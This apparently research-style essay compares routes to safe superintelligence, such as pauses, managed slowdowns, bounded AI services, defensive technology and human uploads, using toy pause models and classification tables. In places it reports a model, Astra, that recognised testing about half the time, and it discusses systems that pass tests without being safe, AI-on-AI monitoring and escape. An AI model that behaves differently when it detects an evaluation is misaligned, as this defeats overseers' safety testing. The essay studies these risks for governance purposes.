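Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for future legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

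Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that people can make the risks very small "with the right choices". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

Six weeks of work could still be valuable if Anthropic used it to fix a serious weakness in its security. But a company has to be willing to act on what it learns. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released Astra anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told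 Fortune (2026) that companies need to use such delays to put serious preventative controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.

### How long should a pause be?

A simple model shows how the benefits of waiting compete with the danger that a pause will fail. All its inputs are invented. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and every decade of paused work halves that risk. The pause has a 3% chance of breaking down each year. If it does, somebody builds superintelligence in a hurry, with a 60% chance of catastrophe. For a planned pause of *T* years, the chance of success is

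0.97^*T* × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5^(*T*/10)) + (1 − 0.97^*T*) × 0.4.

With no pause, the chance of success is 60%. A ten-year pause has a 74% chance of lasting until the end, by which time the risk of failure has fallen to 20%, so the overall chance of success rises to about 70%. A 20-year pause would reduce the risk to 10%, but it has only a 54% chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance falls to 67%. The best length is about 11 years. A pause with no planned end would eventually break down, leaving a 40% chance of success, which is worse than not pausing.

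The best length changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Change to the model | Best length of pause | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 70% |
| 1% yearly chance of breakdown | 24 years | 81% |
| 10% yearly chance of breakdown | 1.4 years | 60% |
| Risk halves every 5 years | 9 years | 77% |
| Risk halves every 50 years | No pause | 60% |
| A breakdown is no worse than building now (40% risk) | 17 years | 76% |
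| A breakdown is much worse (90% risk) | 5 years | 63% |

A pause with a 10% chance of breaking down each year is hardly worth having, since even the best one improves the odds by less than one percentage point. Belrose's objection matches the row where the risk takes 50 years to halve, because researchers then learn too slowly to offset the danger of a breakdown. Fast research also shortens the best pause, because the work is finished sooner. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own models, where delays are longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

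His models have no treaty that can break. Waiting is costly because people die before they can benefit. If *p*₀ is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best delay is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

For a 40% risk that halves every decade, *r* is about 0.069. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which gives a delay of about 6.4 years.

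*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but some of its results change sharply with assumptions about what people value. In its model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately. If they also value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, they should launch immediately.

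People who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival would wait longer. In Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, the main drawback of waiting is the risk of some other existential catastrophe. The best delay is about 38 years if that risk is 0.2% a year, the pause can't break down, and the risk from AI starts at the same 40% and halves every decade. By then, the risk from AI has fallen below 3%.

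The same danger from AI can therefore justify waiting 6, 11 or 38 years, depending on what people lose by waiting. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion without choosing a date. Delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. The risk from synthetic biology could therefore be a reason to hurry, unless people can defend against it without superintelligence.

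Fixing a launch date in advance also means ignoring what people learn while they wait. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers test the system repeatedly and launch early if it keeps passing, or wait longer if it keeps failing. This works better than any fixed date, but only if the people in charge act on the results. A system that can recognise a test could pass without being safe, so they might end the pause too early.

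### What happens after the emergency?

Dai had run into the same problem while writing the 2019 list. At the end of *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, Dai admits to being confused about what happens after a Pivotal Tool has done its job. People would probably need years or decades more to solve alignment fully and stop depending on human safety, and Dai couldn't see how to create a safe environment for that work.

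A pivotal act could be over in a day, but its success would depend on what the tool's owners did for decades afterwards. Suppose they use the tool to destroy every rival's AI chips. They then have to stop anyone from making more until the research is done. In effect they are enforcing a halt without a treaty, and it can fail if they quarrel, lose control of the tool or decide to keep their power. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the chance that the halt fails within 20 years is about 33%.

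People would need less time if they could leave most problems other than alignment to an aligned superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this objection to its own call for broad preparation. According to the objection, people need to solve only alignment in advance, because an aligned superintelligence could help with everything else and a misaligned one would make everything else irrelevant.

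Leaving problems to an aligned superintelligence works for those that will still be open when it arrives, such as finding a cure for a disease. But if one government controls the first aligned superintelligence, that government could decide who has a say in the future before anyone else can ask for advice. People would have to settle that question during the pause.

Other questions might take much longer. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity, already safe from existential catastrophe, works out what it ultimately values before doing anything irreversible. People might debate whether to settle other star systems, for example, or what they owe to digital minds. In the comments on the 2019 list, Shah described a similar idea, a "Great Deliberation" in which people stabilise the world and then decide what to do with it. He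 thought they could wait until after such a period to have any AI pursue human values without supervision.

The Long Reflection first needs a high degree of existential security. A world with a 0.2% yearly chance of failure meets Convergence's standard, but it would have only a 67% chance of completing a reflection that took 200 years. People would also have to stop anyone from acting before it ended, since one group that launched self-replicating probes into space could make the decision for everybody.

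A 20-year halt falls far short of Convergence's standard, but it might be long enough to build institutions or trustworthy AI that could keep the world safe for centuries. Those who propose such a halt therefore need to say which of these they expect to have when it ends, and what they would do if they had neither.

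## Do these routes need new categories?

A halt that ends with strong institutions and one that ends in a scramble would have identical columns in the 2019 table, because none of Dai's seven rows records how a story ends. The rows may still capture most of what matters about the missing routes. Each route can match an existing type, combine existing row values in a new way, or have a property that no row records.

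### Eight new columns

The entries in the next two tables are estimates made for this comparison and don't come from Dai or the routes' advocates. If a route only prepares for another, its entries leave out the difficulty of the later route, as Dai's column for the Research Assistant does.

| | Bounded AI services (CAIS) | Balance among owners' AIs | Defensive technology | Reasoning and negotiation tools |
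|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Ambition and difficulty of the safety work | Medium | High | Low or High | Medium |
| Degree of reliance on human safety | High | High | Medium | High |
| Capability lead needed over competing agents | Low | None | None | None |
| Room to give up capability for safety | Some | No | Some | Some |
| Strong global coordination assumed | No | No | No | No |
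| Controlled access to the aligned AI | No | No | No | No |

| | Halt | Managed slowdown | Enhanced researchers | Uploads made without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | Low | Low | No entry | No entry |
| Ambition and difficulty of the safety work | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Degree of reliance on human safety | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Capability lead needed over competing agents | None | None | None | None |
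| Room to give up capability for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong global coordination assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled access to the aligned AI | No | No | No entry | No entry |

CAIS rates Low on autonomy. Dai defined autonomy as the opposite of having a human in the loop, a definition that applies to a collection of systems as well as to a single machine. Some of the thousands of systems in CAIS act alone, but in Drexler's model people choose the plans. The lead is also Low, because services need a head start over the first dangerous agent, even if no company needs one over its rivals. The entry for room to give up capability is "Some", a compromise between Drexler, who thought bounded services would lose little, and critics who expected agents to outperform them.

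Defensive technology has two entries for difficulty because some defences, such as air filters, need no progress in alignment, while those that only a superintelligence can design need a great deal. Defensive technology relies less on human safety than a balance does, since a filter also protects people from a reckless government, though people still have to install it.

The halt's entry for controlled access could also be "Yes", because a treaty might restrict the use of existing models. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using them, including those anyone can download. The "Yes" for giving up capability is easier to defend, because a halt gives up capability on purpose. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would end the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

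Enhanced researchers and uploads get "Yes" for coordination because both would probably take decades to arrive. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence before 2080 could write "No". Two of their cells are blank because these routes contain no aligned AI. An upload is a person, so it makes little sense to ask whether a person is in the loop.

### Routes that were already on the list

The halt differs from the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver only in whether access is controlled. Strictly, this makes the halt a recombination, but neither story depends on that difference, so it is fairer to call it a match.

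A good argument against this is that people's protection from superintelligence would come entirely from the halt, and would remain if they gave up the medical AI. Dai's table also treats coordination as a condition that the world either meets or doesn't, whereas people who want a halt see achieving coordination as most of the work. Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates world politics, but that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' own interests than people commonly assume. If so, the work of negotiators and inspectors could decide whether a halt happens, but the table reduces that work to a "Yes" in one row.

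But Dai's own description starts with the agreement. In *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, world powers coordinate to limit AI so that researchers have more time, and Dai then adds that "it may be a good idea" to deploy limited AIs meanwhile. Success in this story depends mainly on the agreement. The type has a misleading name, and its entry covers enforcement too briefly, but it describes the same route.

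A permanent ban on superintelligence is different because it isn't an interim measure. It would have the same seven values as a temporary halt, since the table has no row for whether a measure is permanent.

Uploads made by an AI also fit the Pivotal Tool category. Someone with a large lead tells a powerful task AI to copy 50 safety researchers, and the AI then stops and waits. The copied researchers take the place of the destroyed chips. Unlike the chips, the copies would go on working for years after the act, but that doesn't call for a new category, because a Pivotal Tool's owners always need some way to use the time the act gains them.

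### Old values in new combinations

A managed slowdown passes through several of Dai's types. In Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China works like the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver. AIs as capable as top human experts then do alignment research as Research Assistants, though not to preserve a single project's lead. Finally, governments hand part of their authority to aligned AIs, an arrangement somewhere between a Corrigible Singleton and a Sovereign Singleton.

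The table's entries for the slowdown describe only the stage before this handover. The difficulty of the safety work is Medium at that stage because nobody has to trust the AIs yet. They run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. If one escaped, people would prepare to trade with it instead of treating it only as an enemy. After the handover, the autonomy would be High and the difficulty Very High. A single column can't show both stages, but each stage uses values that Dai already had.

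AI tools for reasoning and negotiation recombine elements already in the 2019 list. They resemble a Research Assistant that works for everybody, and the main differences are that nobody needs a lead and that access is open. A forecasting tool also succeeds only if somebody acts on the forecast, whereas a Research Assistant succeeds when it produces good research. The row on human safety already covers this difference, because a minister who ignores a correct warning is showing poor judgement.

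CAIS is harder to classify because it comes in two versions. In the one many supporters of Tool AI want, people hold off building agents for a while and use limited systems in the meantime. If governments enforced this, it would be the same as the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver. Drexler's version has no such ban. Its column is closest to the Research Assistant's, but its safety work is harder, it relies more on human safety, and access is open.

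Drexler's version doesn't seem to need a new row for how people connect the services, even though its safety depends on those connections. Keeping the connected services from becoming an agent is a safety problem, and the row on difficulty covers safety problems of every kind, including the problem of specifying values for a Sovereign Singleton.

The stronger argument for a missing property is that if somebody builds an agent anyway, the outcome depends on whether protective services arrived first. The defensive technology route depends on the same thing, so CAIS doesn't need its own category. CAIS is a recombination, though this is less certain than it is for the reasoning tools.

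### Properties that no row records

A balance among owners' AIs has the same entries as the Corrigible Contender in all seven rows of the table. Suppose ten owners each have an obedient AI, and one of them conquers the other nine. The winner's AI followed orders, competed effectively and gained influence over the future, which is all the Corrigible Contender story requires. But the balance has failed. Since the same event can be a success in one story and a disaster in the other, the seven rows must leave out some difference between them.

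Dai's contenders compete with "comparable" AIs, which suggests a balance, but AIs that are comparable at the start may not stay so. People who rely on a balance need a reason for it to last, such as diversity among the AIs or limits on unequal growth. The versions without obedient AIs fit Dai's categories even worse, because there may be no aligned AI to describe when states deter one another's projects or people trade with AIs that have their own goals. The table has no row for arrangements like these, which hold only while an attacker would lose more than it gained.

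Defensive technology also depends on the offence–defence balance, which is not in the table. Supporters of d/acc set out to change this balance, and a list of success stories should be able to record a route's main aim. One could object that the balance is a background condition for every story, since a Corrigible Contender couldn't save its owner if any hostile AI could release an unstoppable virus. But none of the other stories involves trying to change the balance.

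That gives defensive technology a missing property but doesn't make it a complete story, because it still needs trustworthy AIs to hold off a superintelligence. Like the Research Assistant in 2019, it is a new category that improves the odds of other stories.

Enhanced researchers and uploads made without AI rely on people becoming more capable, and Dai's rows cover whether humans are safe but not how capable they are. The best argument against a new category is that Dai lists "human imitation" as one form a Research Assistant could take. An accurate upload would be the best imitation possible, and an enhanced scientist could do the same job. But an imitation in Dai's sense is an AI, which might sound like a careful scientist while pursuing something else. People want enhanced or uploaded humans so that they don't have to trust such an AI. Buterin's hope of merging with AI, by contrast, is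 close to a Corrigible Contender with a faster connection to its owner.

### Sorting by something other than the kind of AI

Later schemes do not name every story after an AI. Convergence Analysis sorts stories by the final state of the world and discusses three possibilities. A moratorium indefinitely prevents AI development above some limit. An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses one, that can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. In defensive acceleration, defence stays permanently ahead of attack.

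This works well for halts and defences, but it merges stories that Dai listed separately. A leviathan could be a Sovereign Singleton or a tool used by a government agency, and Dai's columns for the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool differ in three of the seven rows. The scheme also has no obvious place for reasoning tools or enhanced researchers, which might help reach any of the three end states.

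Martin, Bullock and Katzke sort paths by what governments and their advisers would do in the coming years. Under cooperative development, regulation gives careful developers time to spread defensive AI before dangerous AI arrives. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies races to build aligned AI first. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or pause the most advanced AI work.

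In this comparison, the choice among the three strategies depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could replace any remote worker. Someone who expects such AI in 30 years and thinks today's alignment methods are nearly sufficient should prefer cooperative development, while someone who expects it in three years and thinks alignment needs fundamentally new ideas should prefer a moratorium. If it were due in 2027, a moratorium might be worthwhile even if alignment were easy, because societies would have had no time to prepare for misuse or conflict. The comparison assumes that governments could carry out all three strategies, so it sets aside the most common objection to a moratorium, which is that they couldn't.

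Unlike Dai's table, this scheme also covers whether people could change course later. Countries that cooperate can tighten their rules into a moratorium, but a country that has started a race will find it hard to win back its rivals' trust. One drawback is that the scheme's cooperative development category combines several routes that fail for different reasons. Defences can fail because viruses are easier to make than vaccines, and advice can fail because presidents ignore it.

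MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios that differ in how states respond to AI. It rates each for loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in, meaning that harmful values or conditions become permanent. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to stop AI development and later use them. This is the only scenario without a High rating, although the paper lists "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. The other three scenarios are a US national project, a "Light-Touch" world much like today's, and mutual threats of sabotage.

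Most of the placements in the next table are inferences, because the schemes explicitly place only a few of the routes.

| Route | Convergence | Martin, Bullock and Katzke | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded AI services | No clear place | Cooperative development | Light-Touch |
| Balance among AIs or states | No clear place | Cooperative development | Light-Touch, or Threat of Sabotage for states |
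| Defensive technology | Defensive acceleration | Cooperative development | Light-Touch |
| Reasoning and negotiation tools | No clear place | Cooperative development | No clear place |
| Halt | Moratorium | Global moratorium | Off Switch and Halt |
| Managed slowdown | Moratorium, then perhaps a leviathan | Global moratorium, then cooperative development | Off Switch and Halt |
| Enhanced or uploaded researchers | A use of time during a moratorium | A use of time during a moratorium | A use of time during a halt |

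Which category defensive technology belongs to depends on how the routes are sorted. Convergence lists it as one of three ways the long-term future could be secure. Martin, Bullock and Katzke make it the central idea of a strategy that also includes regulation and perhaps treaties. MIRI treats it as an attempt to rescue a world with little regulation, and is pessimistic because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

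*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes another approach and groups experts by what they expect, such as whether superintelligent systems would escape human control. This helps explain why people disagree, but two people who both expect systems to escape could still work on different routes, such as a treaty and gene editing.

### Types, rows or end states

The simplest fix would be to add three types to Dai's list, for a balance of power, defensive technology and more capable people. The resulting eight types would still be easy to remember, but they would mix kinds of AI with kinds of protection. A plan with several stages, such as Plan A, would also need its own type or have to appear under several.

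Another fix is to add two rows, one for what provides most of the protection and one for whether the result could be final. The first row needs about five possible answers: the AI itself, an agreement, deterrence, defences, or people's own knowledge and ability.

| Type or route | What does most of the protecting | Could the result be final? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | AI | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | AI | No |
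| Corrigible Contender | AI | Yes |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Agreement | No |
| Research Assistant | Depends on what follows | No |
| Bounded AI services | AI, within limits on its tasks | Only if nobody builds a dangerous agent |
| Balance among AIs | Deterrence | Only if nobody outgrows the rest |
| Defensive technology | Defences | Only if defence stays ahead |
| Reasoning and negotiation tools | People | No |
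| Halt | Agreement | Only if permanent |
| Managed slowdown | Agreement, then AI | Only after the handover |
| Enhanced or uploaded researchers | People | No |

The new rows separate a balance from the Corrigible Contender, and a permanent ban from a temporary halt. They also reveal a bias in the 2019 list, since none of its types relies mainly on deterrence, defences or people. But they make the test less informative. Adding five possible protectors and a yes-or-no answer on finality raises the number of possible columns from 1,296 to 12,960, so nearly any future route will count as a recombination.

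The most thorough fix would be to list means and end states separately. The Sovereign Singleton and the Corrigible Contender describe worlds that could last, while Dai's other types are ways to reach one. Anyone who proposed a pivotal act would then also have to choose an ending, which is the part Dai found confusing. But some routes would appear on both lists. A halt is a means for Scher and colleagues and an end state for people who never want superintelligence. Defensive technology could gain ten years or protect people permanently, depending on how well it works.

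Adding the two rows is probably the best fix. The row on finality covers the same question as a separate list of end states would, and it lets a route's supporters give a conditional answer. The row on protection covers everything the three extra types would add, though people could still use those types as convenient names.

### Would a funder decide differently?

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on either research on corrigible AI or research on chip verification, which would let countries check how others use their AI chips. Judged by the 2019 list, corrigibility looks like the better choice. It is central to the Corrigible Contender and would help the owners of a Pivotal Tool. Verification clearly helps only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, and the table lists coordination as an assumption in that story, which gives a funder little reason to pay for it.

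The other schemes make verification look more valuable. A moratorium can't work without it, and countries that jointly set up an AI leviathan would want to inspect it. Even Buterin's decentralised programme includes special chips for an emergency pause. For Martin, Bullock and Katzke, the value of verification would depend on the foundation's views about alignment, since it is much less useful to a country trying to win a race than to a moratorium.

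Other researchers have looked for policies that make sense under many plans. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine approaches and finds that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all of them. A bigger American lead over China is less valuable in approaches that try to preserve an international balance of power. Verification is probably desirable in fewer approaches than cybersecurity but in more than a bigger American lead. IFP, a technology policy think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that an agreement remains possible if both countries later want one.

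The choice of scheme can therefore determine whether verification gets any funding, but it helps much less in choosing which kind to fund. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. This processor could make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. They expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance.

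Samar Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The problem is time, not space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%.

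If work began in January 2027, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. That would be too late if superintelligence arrived in 2030, as it does without a deal in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Equipment for monitoring whole data centres is closer to being ready. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

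A smaller grant could answer the more immediate question of whether software can detect AI training that owners deliberately disguise. In tests with cooperative data centres, software has recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to hide their training. The foundation could hire one team to hide training runs and another to find them. If the second team often missed the hidden runs, a government would know not to rely on this software in a treaty, and the foundation could move the rest of its money to something else.

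### Which routes need the others

Most of these routes depend on at least one other, although classifying them separately can make them look like alternatives. For example, defensive technology works better when no attacker is far ahead, and a balance among AIs is more stable when defences make a surprise attack likely to fail.

| Route | What it depends on most |
|---|---|
| Bounded AI services | Defensive technology or a ban, in case somebody builds a dangerous agent |
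| Balance among AIs | Defensive technology, and perhaps an agreement to limit unequal growth |
| Defensive technology | A balance among AIs if the attacker is superintelligent, and a halt or slowdown if time is short |
| Reasoning and negotiation tools | Another route for leaders to choose once they understand the danger |
| Temporary halt | Human researchers, perhaps enhanced ones, who can solve alignment before it fails |
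| Managed slowdown | AI researchers that people can supervise, and reasoning tools to help governments decide |
| Enhanced researchers | A halt or slowdown that lasts for decades |
| Uploads made without AI | A halt or slowdown that lasts for decades |
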